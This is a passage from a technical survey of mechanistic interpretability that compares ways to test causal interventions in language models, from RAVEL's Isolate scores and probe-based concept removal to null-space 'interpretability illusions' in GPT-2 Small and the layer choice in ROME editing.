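As an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues trained a combination of multi-task DAS and multi-task masking, which reached a Disentangle score of 0.87 in Gemma-2-2B. If an autoencoder scores well below 0.87 on the same model, the model's failure to separate the attributes can't fully explain the low score, because the reference method separated them better. The comparison is a little uneven, since the reference method trained for ten passes over the data and the autoencoder masks for only two.

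Papers name the scores differently. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses "disentangle" for how well other answers are preserved and "isolation" for the combined score, which is almost the reverse of the original usage.

### Should Paris stay in Europe?

The Isolate score assumes that one attribute can change while all the others stay the same. Huang and colleagues point out that a city's country determines its continent, but their scoring treats the continent like any other attribute. When an intervention replaces Paris's country with Tokyo's, "Europe" therefore counts as correct and "Asia" as an error. Mueller and colleagues build the same assumption into their causal model, which looks up country, continent and language from the city as separate variables.

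A network might instead look up the country and derive the continent from it. The continent would then depend on the target variable, so a faithful intervention that changes the country to Japan should also change the continent to Asia.

Suppose a test covers country, continent and language, and the two cities in every pair are on different continents. A perfect country swap has a Cause score of 100%. It preserves every answer about language but changes every answer about continent, so its Isolate score is 50% and its Disentangle score is 75%. A swap could therefore lose a quarter of the maximum score because the network responded exactly as its mechanism requires.

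The right prediction also depends on the layer of the swap. If the network has already derived the continent and stored it separately, changing the country should leave "Europe" in place. If it derives the continent later, the answer should change to "Asia".

Some evidence from Llama 2 suggests that it stores a city's attributes separately. With plain DAS, swapping the subspace for any city attribute also tended to change the continent and the timezone, but this happened much less with multi-task DAS. If the network derived the continent from the country after the swapped layer, a swap that actually set the country to Japan would also have changed the continent from Europe to Asia. But multi-task DAS trains the swap to change one answer and keep the others the same, so it may have found a way to produce these outputs without setting the country variable.

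It is useful to run the test in both directions. If the network derives the continent from the country, changing the country should change the continent, but changing the continent should not change the country. Huang and colleagues name two benchmarks that take entailments into account, MQuAKE and RippleEdits. Both come from research on model editing, which changes what a model has stored.

### What a low Isolate score can mean

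Even for attributes that don't entail each other, a low Isolate score is ambiguous. If swapping the country also changes the model's answer for the language of Paris to Japanese, the method may have chosen directions that encode more than the country. Or the model may not represent country and language separately at that site, in which case no other directions would do better. Huang and colleagues treat this second possibility as a finding about how the model organizes its knowledge.

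Comparing methods on the same network helps show whether a low score comes from the method or the network. For the country variable, multi-task training raised the Isolate score from 30.1% to 82.7% with the same model and data, so plain DAS's low score was mostly due to its training objective. But country and language were hard to separate with all five methods that train on labels or swaps, as were latitude and longitude, which makes it more likely that the network itself links them.

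This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because Huang and colleagues applied all five methods to one layer and one token at a time. They acknowledge that an attribute may be spread over several tokens or layers. For the country subspace of multi-task DAS, the Isolate score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a low score at layer 8 doesn't mean that the model never separates the attributes.

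Some overlap may come from how the answers are written. In RAVEL, many timezone names begin with the continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai". A swap that changes the continent can therefore also change the first word of the timezone, regardless of what the model has stored about local time.

### Attributes that nobody asks about

A high Isolate score covers only the attributes in the test. RAVEL doesn't test the population of Paris, its river or its mayor, so a swap that changed the model's answers about all three could still score 100%. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their label-based measures, which can assess only concepts with reliable correct answers. Those concepts are a small part of what a language model encodes.

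The limit matters more for methods trained to keep other answers the same. RAVEL tests on new cities in one setting and new prompt templates in another, but both settings use the same attributes in training and testing. Multi-task DAS may therefore learn to preserve only the five other attributes of a city. A stricter test would leave one attribute out of training and then check whether the intervention changes the model's answers about it.

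Researchers also choose how strongly to protect the other attributes. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trained a subspace for the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B, using five training pairs about language for every pair about one of the other five attributes. A different ratio could change the balance between Cause and Isolate, so subspaces trained with the same method but different ratios aren't necessarily comparable.

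Like IIA, the Isolate score counts only whether each output matches the expected answer. An intervention that lowers the probability of "French" from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore doesn't reduce the score.

### Correct answers in the wrong language

The drift out of the required language that *Beyond Accuracy* (November 2026) found is a practical case of the same problem. The study examines interventions meant to improve mathematical reasoning in many languages. They are based on the idea that language-specific information in the middle layers interferes with reasoning, so removing some of it may help.

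The researchers estimated a language subspace in Qwen2.5-7B from translations of the same mathematics problems. One method was to average the activations for each language and find the main directions in which the averages differ. They then weakened the activation's component in this subspace in the middle layers and strengthened it in the upper layers, which the original proposal reserves for expressing the answer in the right language. They made these edits only while the model was reading the prompt, and tested them on 250 grade-school problems in each of 11 languages.

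Accuracy is the share of answers with the correct number, and *joint accuracy* is the share that have the correct number and are in the language of the question. The table compares the model without intervention to the version of this method with the highest accuracy and the version with the highest joint accuracy.

| Intervention | Accuracy | In the question's language | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
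| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, at half the reference strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, at the reference strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The version with ten directions has the highest accuracy, 2.95 percentage points higher than without intervention, but this gain comes entirely from correct answers that failed the language check. Their share of all responses, calculated by subtracting joint accuracy from accuracy, rose from 0.18% to 11.93%. The share of responses that were correct and in the right language fell by 8.80 percentage points.

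The model may find the problems easier in another language. Some answers may also have become correct because they now fit within the 512-token limit on responses. A response in English usually needs fewer tokens than one in Telugu, and without intervention 78.8% of the Telugu responses reached the limit.

The researchers tested whether changing the language of part of the prompt could produce such gains without any intervention on activations. They kept each question in its original language but put the worked examples and the answer cue into English or Chinese. In Qwen2.5, across the nine remaining languages, the English version raised accuracy by 1.78 percentage points but lowered joint accuracy by 40.49 points. The Chinese version raised accuracy by 3.42 points but lowered joint accuracy by 58.22 points. An accuracy gain of this size is therefore weak evidence that an intervention has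 removed interference from the model's reasoning.

The version with one direction is more promising, since it improved joint accuracy by 1.60 points and almost always kept the language. However, the researchers tried 37 versions and chose this one using the same problems they evaluated it on. Twelve of the 37 improved accuracy, but only three improved joint accuracy, and only one of those gains remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers say the result needs confirmation on new problems.

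## Testing what the changed activation still encodes

RAVEL tests an intervention with further prompts to the network, so it detects only damage that changes an answer. Researchers can also apply probes to the changed activation itself. The probe for the target variable should output the new value, and the probes for other variables should output the same values as before. This kind of check grew out of work on removing concepts from activations, where damage to other information soon became a problem.

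### Concept removal and amnesic probing

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), a common method for removing a concept from activations. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects the classifier's direction out of every activation. A new classifier can often still predict the concept from what remains, because several directions carry partial information about it. INLP repeats the two steps until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

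In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical information BERT uses to predict words. They reasoned that if removing a property makes the predictions worse, BERT was using it. When they removed a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on, in 12 categories) from the final layer, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing information about where phrases end barely changed BERT's accuracy (94.0% before, 94.3% after), even though a probe could read this property with 83.1% accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with a property's importance for word prediction.

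Two controls test what caused the damage. The first removes the same number of random directions. For part of speech, this left accuracy at 89.7%, so most of the damage came from the specific directions INLP chose. The second gives the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrains the output step. If accuracy returns, losing the property is enough to explain the damage. Accuracy returned fully for part of speech, but only to 73.8% for syntactic dependencies (relations such as subject and object). For these, INLP had removed 738 directions out of BERT's 768 dimensions, so it must have removed other information too.

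### When a probe relies on correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that INLP can damage other information even when the concept has its own direction. To see why, suppose an activation has two numbers, (c, t), where the sign of c gives the concept and the sign of t gives the answer to the network's task. The training examples are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1).

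The sign of c alone identifies the concept in all four. But a classifier that separates the two values by the widest possible margin uses the direction (1, 1)/√2. Every example then lies 1.41 from the boundary, whereas two of them would lie only 1 away if the classifier used c alone. Removing this direction gives

(1, 1) → (0, 0) and (−1, −1) → (0, 0)

(3, −1) → (2, −2) and (−3, 1) → (−2, 2)

The first two examples no longer encode their task answer, and the other two still encode the concept. A second round of INLP would remove the direction (1, −1) and leave only zeros.

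Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that a maximum-margin classifier for a concept also gives weight to task features when those features separate the examples closest to the boundary, even if the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy. To test the consequences, they trained task classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so that the classifiers did not learn to use it. Removing the concept should then have had no effect. But on a synthetic task, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance (50%). On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, it did so whenever the concept and the answer were correlated. Kumar and colleagues point out that someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that these classifiers had used the concept.

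The random-direction control would probably not reveal this error, because random directions rarely coincide with the task features. Giving the labels back is a better check, although it can restore some accuracy simply because the concept correlates with the answer.

Newer methods do less damage because they remove fewer directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the BERT study. INLP used 765 projections to remove a finer division into 45 parts of speech, which reduced word-prediction accuracy to 14.6%. The same number of random projections reduced it further, to 4.9%, so the drop is not evidence that BERT uses the property. Mean projection removes one direction per category, based on the difference between that category's average activation and the average of the rest. Removing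 these 45 directions reduced accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%.

Even a method that removes fewer directions has to change any other feature that helps to predict the concept if it is to prevent linear classifiers from recovering the concept. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), earlier attempts to keep more of the task information allowed linear classifiers to recover some of the concept.

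### Setting a new value

Instead of removing a property, researchers can give it a different value. The literature calls this a *counterfactual* intervention. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced a method of this kind, AlterRep, which reuses INLP's directions. For a property with two values, it computes

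h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w · h| w and h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w · h| w

The sums run over INLP's directions w, which are orthogonal unit vectors. h_N is what remains of the activation after INLP removes these directions, and α sets the strength of the change. If w · h is −0.5 and α is 4, the projection on w becomes 2 in h⁺ and −2 in h⁻. All of INLP's classifiers then predict the same new value, and h_N stays the same.

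One experiment changed BERT's information about clause boundaries in sentences such as "The skater that the officers love [MASK] happy". The verb should be "is", because it belongs to "the skater". If BERT represented the verb as part of the clause about the officers, "are" would become more likely. Probes could read the clause boundaries from every layer, but only changes to the middle layers affected the verb as English grammar predicts.

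### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues turned the two aims of changing the target and preserving the rest into scores. They use *validation probes*, which play no part in the intervention and only check its result. Each probe gives a probability for every value of a property. The total variation distance between two such distributions is

δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The scores are

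completeness, when setting a value = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal)

completeness, when removing a property = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(P_after, P_uniform)

selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

P_goal gives probability 1 to the intended value. P_uniform gives probability 1/k to each of the property's k values, since a perfect removal should leave no value more likely than another. The number m is the largest possible distance from P_before, so selectivity also runs from 0 to 1. Completeness concerns the target property, while selectivity concerns the other properties. Researchers average both over the test examples before computing reliability.

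Take "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", and suppose an intervention makes the subject plural. Afterward, the probe for the subject's number gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The probe for the number of "keys" gave "plural" 0.8 before the intervention and gives it 0.6 now. The distance is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so

selectivity = 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75

reliability = 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / (0.9 + 0.75) ≈ 0.82

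Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low whenever either score is low. Doing nothing might give a completeness of 0.01 and a selectivity of 1. The ordinary average, which RAVEL's Disentangle score uses, would be about 0.5, but the harmonic mean is only 0.02.

The validation probes need their own training data because some interventions change the activation until a particular probe predicts the new value, so testing with that probe would always indicate success. Canby and colleagues train the validation probes on a subset of sentences in which the subject's number and the noun's number are unrelated. The two are correlated in ordinary text, so a noun probe trained on it could predict a different value even after an intervention that had changed only the subject's number. They deliberately leave the correlation in the data used to build the interventions,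 because researchers often cannot remove it in practice.

### The results for BERT

The experiment used Wikipedia sentences and intervened on the activation at the [MASK] position. Besides INLP and AlterRep, it included RLACE, which learns a single projection against a classifier trained to recover the concept. Three other methods, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, come from research on small input changes that cause misclassification. They use the gradient of a non-linear probe to make the probe predict the opposite grammatical number, changing each component of the activation by at most ε.

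The table gives the scores in BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Sets a value, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Sets a value, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
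| INLP | Removes, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both scores. Even AlterRep, which changed the subject's number completely according to the probe, had a selectivity of only 0.72. The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. This may mean that BERT encodes number less linearly in its earlier layers.

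The selectivity scores rest on weaker evidence than the completeness scores. The validation probe for the subject's number was 99.4% accurate, and the one for the nearby noun's number was 88.4% accurate. But about 81.5% of the nearby nouns in the test sentences are singular, so a probe that always predicted "singular" would be almost as accurate as the second probe.

### A larger effect with more collateral change

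Canby and colleagues also measured how the final-layer interventions affected BERT's output. Without intervention, BERT preferred the correct verb form in 98.6% of the test sentences. Successfully reversing the subject's number should make BERT prefer the other form, so a larger drop in accuracy means a more effective intervention.

More reliable interventions generally had larger effects. AlterRep reduced accuracy to almost zero at most strengths. The gradient-based methods were an exception, because their effect on the output kept growing as ε rose past 0.112, where they were most reliable. At the strengths with the largest effect, completeness was almost perfect but selectivity was much lower. Choosing ε by its effect on the verb would therefore have done more damage to the information about the nearby noun.

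Some of the additional effect may be legitimate, because completeness was also still rising. The experiment does not separate this part from any effect of the collateral change. But it does show that an intervention can become more effective and less faithful at the same time, which cannot be seen from the verb alone.

### An intervention built from the output

More recent work applies the same scores to an intervention that uses no probe. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, change the activation so as to increase the margin

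logit("are") − logit("is")

The method is called HDMI, for hidden-state driven margin intervention. In the final layer, each logit is the dot product of the activation with that word's output vector, plus a constant. The gradient of the margin is therefore the output vector for "are" minus the one for "is", and the method repeatedly adds this difference to the activation.

Subtracting the logit of "is" matters because a change that raises the logit of "are" can raise that of "is" even more. For example, if the output vector for "is" pointed in the same direction as the one for "are" but was twice as long, a change that raised the logit of "are" by 1 would raise that of "is" by 2. When Khorasani and colleagues trained only for the target word in Llama-3-8B, completeness fell from 0.94 to 0.74, while selectivity stayed at 0.81.

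The next table shows their results on the same kind of agreement sentences, for Llama-3-8B and a much smaller model, Pythia-70M.

| Method | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Llama: reliability | Pythia: completeness | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
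| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The paper's appendix gives different Pythia scores for PGD, but they are identical to PGD's Llama scores, which looks like a copying error. AlterRep again did better than the gradient-based methods in Llama but worse in Pythia. HDMI was the most reliable method in both models. It also did well on most tasks from CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical property. On one task in Llama, however, FGSM beat it 0.96 to 0.63.

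On CausalGym, the property to preserve was the type of the most recent preposition. Some CausalGym sentences, such as "John walked because", contain no preposition. On a task made up of such sentences, a perfect selectivity score would mean little, because there would be no preposition type to preserve.

HDMI's high completeness does not show whether it made the subject plural or acted directly on the upcoming verb. The validation probe can hardly distinguish the two, because subject and verb have the same number in grammatical sentences. A probe trained to read the subject's number just before the verb can therefore succeed by reading the upcoming verb's number. The same doubt applies to BERT's final-layer results. Making the subject and the nearby noun independent in the probe's training data does not help, since the subject and verb still agree in number.

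### Probes that read what the network ignores

A validation probe may also respond to information that has no effect on the network. Joshi and colleagues observe that many probes can reach the same accuracy using different directions, so accuracy does not show which direction the network uses.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how a probe can end up with directions the network ignores. They study linear probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

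weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of *ridge regularization*, a penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance with the target of 0.5, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without regularization, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe depends mostly on a direction in which the activations hardly vary. With λ/n = 0.1, they are about 0.45 and 0.01.

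They tested such probes in Llama-2-7B with prompts that end in "was born in 19", and swapped the activations' components along the probe's direction between two people. The unregularized probe predicted the year best, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for a regularized one. But swapping along its direction did not bring the model's answer closer to the source's decade, and the mean squared error stayed at 13.7. Swapping along the regularized probe's direction reduced this error to 7.1, and swapping along a direction trained with DAS reduced it to 6.4.

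The comparison somewhat favors the regularized probe, since Emneby and colleagues chose λ based on how well the swaps worked. They also fitted and scored the probes on the same examples, so part of the unregularized probe's accuracy in Llama is probably due to overfitting. But the unregularized probe failed in the same way on a toy transformer, where overfitting cannot be the explanation because the data covered every possible sequence of up to eight symbols.

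Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in Gemma-2-9B in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They removed sparse autoencoder features that mattered to a probe for truthfulness. Removing features that also strongly influenced the model's answer switched it between "True" and "False" for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe switched the answer for 6% of statements, but shifted the probe's output almost five times as much.

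These results matter for completeness and selectivity because Canby and colleagues choose their validation probes by accuracy. An intervention could score well on completeness by changing features that only the probe uses, or score poorly on selectivity because of a change that has no effect on the model.

### Information that probes miss

Conversely, a probe may miss information that survives in a form it cannot read. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could read it again, with accuracy only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can find, and later layers can make the rest linearly readable.

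Non-linear validation probes reduce this risk, and Canby and colleagues use them for their main results. INLP and RLACE appeared more complete and less selective with linear probes, so the scores depend partly on the type of probe. The ranking of the methods within each layer stayed the same.

Selectivity, like RAVEL's Isolate score, covers only the properties that researchers choose to test. In the BERT experiment, it covers only the number of the nearby noun. Davies and Khakzar (2024) warn in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that researchers cannot know in advance which properties a model represents, and that the properties familiar from human grammar may not be the important ones.

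### Probes on unfamiliar activations

Validation probes are trained on natural activations but applied to changed ones, which may be unlike anything in their training data. Canby and colleagues use this to explain why INLP's completeness is only 0.33 while AlterRep's is 1.00, even though both methods use the same classifiers. When AlterRep makes a subject plural, the result corresponds to a real sentence, one with "the boys with the keys". INLP instead removes number, and they argue that no English sentence has a subject without a number. The probe's training data therefore includes no activations with number missing, and its output on them may be arbitrary.

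They conclude that the problem is the idea of removing a property, more than any particular method of removing it. They use this to answer Kumar and colleagues' broader criticism of probe-based interventions, arguing that the most serious failures occur mainly with removal and that researchers should set a property's value instead.

The scores only partly support this. A probe without evidence might rely on how common each value is. About 70% of the subjects are singular, so a perfect removal would then have a completeness of roughly 0.6 instead of 1. INLP's 0.33 is lower than that, which suggests either that the probe behaves unpredictably or that INLP leaves much of the information in place. Selectivity does not favor setting values, since both removal methods scored slightly higher on it than AlterRep and far higher than the gradient-based methods.

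Canby and colleagues also object that the earlier evidence concerns whether a model can be fine-tuned to use a property after its removal, not whether an existing model already uses it. This objection does not fully answer Kumar and colleagues, who kept their classifiers frozen during removal in their main experiments and still found the damage. The mechanism they identified, a probe that relies on correlated features, could also affect AlterRep, because AlterRep changes the activation along INLP's directions.

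Setting a value has a practical advantage because researchers can compare the result with a natural activation. For example, they could run BERT on "the boys with the keys [MASK] the door" and check whether intervening on the singular version produces a similar activation, including in directions that no probe uses.

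## Changing the output through a dormant direction

In the toy network that answers questions about cities, setting the number c to 1 makes the answer "France", although c is 0 for every city. Swapping c between two runs cannot have this effect, because it only replaces a 0 with another 0. But Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap along a direction that mixes c with something else can. They call this an interpretability illusion. The output changes as if the swap had set the target variable, but the effect runs through a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs.

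### How two ineffective directions combine

A swap along a direction can change the output only if two things are true. The source and base activations must differ along the direction, and a change along it must be able to affect the output. If the network uses a direction to carry the target variable, that direction has both properties. Makelov and colleagues point out that a swap can also get them from two unrelated directions:

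- A *disconnected* direction, n, differs between the two runs, but no change along it affects the output. In an MLP, it can come from the null space of the output matrix.
- A *dormant* direction, r, can affect the output, but it has almost the same value in both runs.

Swapping along n alone does nothing because the rest of the network doesn't use it. Swapping along r alone does nothing because there is no difference to copy. Now let n and r be orthogonal vectors of length 1, and swap along their sum, scaled back to length 1:

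v = (n + r)/√2

Write Δ for h_source − h_base. Since the two activations have the same value along r, r · Δ = 0, and the difference between their projections on v comes entirely from n:

p_source − p_base = v · Δ = (n · Δ)/√2

The swap adds this difference times v to the base activation:

h_patched = h_base + ½ (n · Δ)(n + r)

Suppose the next computation multiplies the activation by a matrix W. Because n is in the null space of W, Wn = 0, which leaves

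W h_patched = W h_base + ½ (n · Δ) Wr

The last term is the whole effect of the swap. Its size depends on a difference along n, which the network normally ignores, and its content depends on r, which normally stays constant.

Equal parts of n and r give the largest effect. With v = n cos α + r sin α, the factor ½ becomes cos α sin α, which is greatest at α = 45°. So if a method that trains a direction for its effect on the output, such as DAS, finds a direction of this kind, the direction should contain roughly equal parts of n and r.

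### A network with three hidden numbers

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its weights are (1, 0, 1) going in and (0, 2, 1) going out, so

h = (x, 0, x) and output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first hidden unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed, so it is dormant. The third carries the input to the output.

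Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, their projections are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the swap gives

h_patched = (1, 0, 1) + (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (3, 2, 1)

output = 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

| Swapped into the base run | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
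| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last two swaps have the same effect on the output for every pair of inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy would be 100% for both. But in the last row, the third unit, which normally carries the input, still holds 1. The swap created the difference of 4 in the output by setting the second unit to 2, a value that no input produces. If the third unit is the network's mechanism for copying x, this swap is effective but not faithful.

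### The null-space test

In a large model, researchers don't know in advance which directions are disconnected or dormant. Inside an MLP, however, they can calculate the null space of the output matrix W, and split any direction v into a part within the null space and a part at right angles to it, in what is called the *row space*:

v = v_null + v_row

Only v_row can affect the layer's output, but both parts help to determine how large the change is. As Wu and colleagues write it out, a swap along v changes the layer's output by

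(v_null · Δ) W v_row + (v_row · Δ) W v_row

The first term uses a difference that the layer's output does not normally reflect. To measure how much a swap depends on this difference, Makelov and colleagues remove v_null and swap along v_row alone. If the effect mostly disappears, they take this as evidence of an illusion. They also swap the layer's whole activation and check whether natural inputs differ more along v_null than along v_row.

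### How GPT-2 Small identifies the indirect object

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, an early 12-layer OpenAI model, on a task called indirect object identification. For example, if a sentence first mentions Mary and John together and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task suited them because Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had already identified the attention heads involved. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

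Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that works in roughly three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and pass on the position of its first occurrence.
2. *S-Inhibition Heads* in layers 7 and 8, counting from 0, move this information to the last token. (S stands for the subject, the repeated name.)
3. *Name Mover Heads* in later layers use it to direct their attention away from "John" and toward "Mary", which they copy to the output.

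The information includes both the repeated name and its position, but position matters more. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the heads in the first step with the same heads' output on other sentences. Changing the position reduced the logit difference between the names almost as much as disrupting the S-Inhibition Heads directly, while changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect.

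This circuit contains no MLPs. The model can still do the task when any one MLP after the first is removed, but not when all of them are. Wang and colleagues kept the circuit's heads and the MLPs, set everything else to its average value, and still obtained 87% of the full model's logit difference. The MLP in layer 8 is a good place to look for an illusion because it sits between heads that send the position and heads that use it, but seems to contribute little to the task itself.

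### The results in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues chose the position of the repeated name as the target variable. A typical pair of prompts is:

- Base: "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to"
- Source: "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to"

The right answer in both the base run and the source run is "Mary". The model has to avoid the second name in the base run and the first name in the source run. A successful swap gives the base run the source's position, so the model should avoid "Mary" and wrongly answer "John".

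They used DAS to train one direction in the hidden activation of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in the training data. For comparison, they calculated which residual-stream direction most strongly shifts the attention of three Name Mover Heads from one name to the other. This calculation uses knowledge of the circuit and needs no training on swaps.

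They measured the effect by the fractional decrease in the logit difference between the correct and the wrong name:

decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the swap / logit difference before)

A decrease of 0% means no effect, and one above 100% means the model favors the wrong name. The last column of the table gives interchange accuracy, the share of swaps that changed which name the model favors.

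| What the researchers swapped | Logit-difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
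| Attention-based direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Intervening along the MLP direction almost halved the logit difference. Swapping the MLP's whole activation instead made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, so the natural difference between the two runs in this layer cannot explain the result. Removing the null-space part of the direction left an effect of only 13.5%. The two parts had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split that the derivation predicts.

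Makelov and colleagues also measured the MLP's output to the residual stream along the attention-based direction. Without intervention, this output depended only weakly on the position of the repeated name. After the swap, the dependence was strong and had the opposite sign. This is more direct evidence for a dormant pathway than the decrease in the logit difference, because it shows the MLP sending the Name Mover Heads a signal that it hardly sends on natural inputs.

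By contrast, removing the null-space part of the residual-stream direction reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. This direction was also similar to the attention-based one, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Only the S-Inhibition Heads wrote values along it that depended on the position of the repeated name. These checks connect the direction to both the heads that send the signal and the heads that receive it.

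The comparison between the two sites is not quite exact, because no direction in the residual stream is in the null space of everything that follows. Makelov and colleagues instead used the directions that don't affect where the three Name Mover Heads attend. These directions can still affect other heads, which may be why the "null-space" part had an effect of 13.9% instead of 0%.

A larger subspace gave the same contrast. With 100 dimensions, the MLP swap produced a 62% decrease and 13% accuracy. The researchers then split each direction into its null-space and row-space parts and swapped all the parts separately, so that differences in the null space could no longer change the row space. The decrease fell to 17% and the accuracy to 2%. In the residual stream, both figures stayed high under the same procedure, at 200% and 86%.

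### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues expect to find directions like this in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. Their argument has two parts:

- A dormant direction should exist because an MLP's hidden activation typically has four times as many dimensions as the residual stream, and its output matrix has full rank. Some change to the hidden activation can therefore produce any desired change to the residual stream, including the signal that the later component uses.
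- A disconnected direction should exist because the MLP receives the signal as part of its input. Its hidden activation will usually still contain the information in a linearly readable form, even within the null space of the output matrix. They found that the MLP's non-linear step approximately preserves the geometry this requires.

Neither part depends on what the MLP has learned. To test this, they trained a direction in the hidden activation of an MLP with random weights. They kept the real MLP's output and added only the difference that the swap made to the random MLP's output. This direction reduced the logit difference even more than the one in the real MLP. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so the success of such a swap depends more on where the layer is than on what it computes.

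### Editing facts at layers that do not store them

The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about model editing. ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, permanently changes the output matrix of one MLP, for example to make a model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower:

W_new = W + a bᵀ

For an activation h, the edit adds (b · h) a to the layer's output. The vector b determines which activations trigger the edit, and a determines what it adds. The edit is *rank-one* because the matrix it adds is the product of two vectors.

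ROME's designers chose which layers to edit partly by *causal tracing*. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model can no longer recall the fact, then restores the original activations at one place and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing identifies the best layers to edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had recalled correctly.

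A fact's tracing effect did not predict how well editing it would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little of the fact.

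Success rates this high varied little within a layer, so there was little for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. They suggested that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so, which would let an edit at one layer override information from others. They considered this surprising because transformer layers are not interchangeable.

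Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism. A swap along v adds (v · Δ) Wv to the layer's output, which has the same form as a rank-one edit. For any one swap, the edit with

a = (v · Δ) Wv and b · h_base = 1

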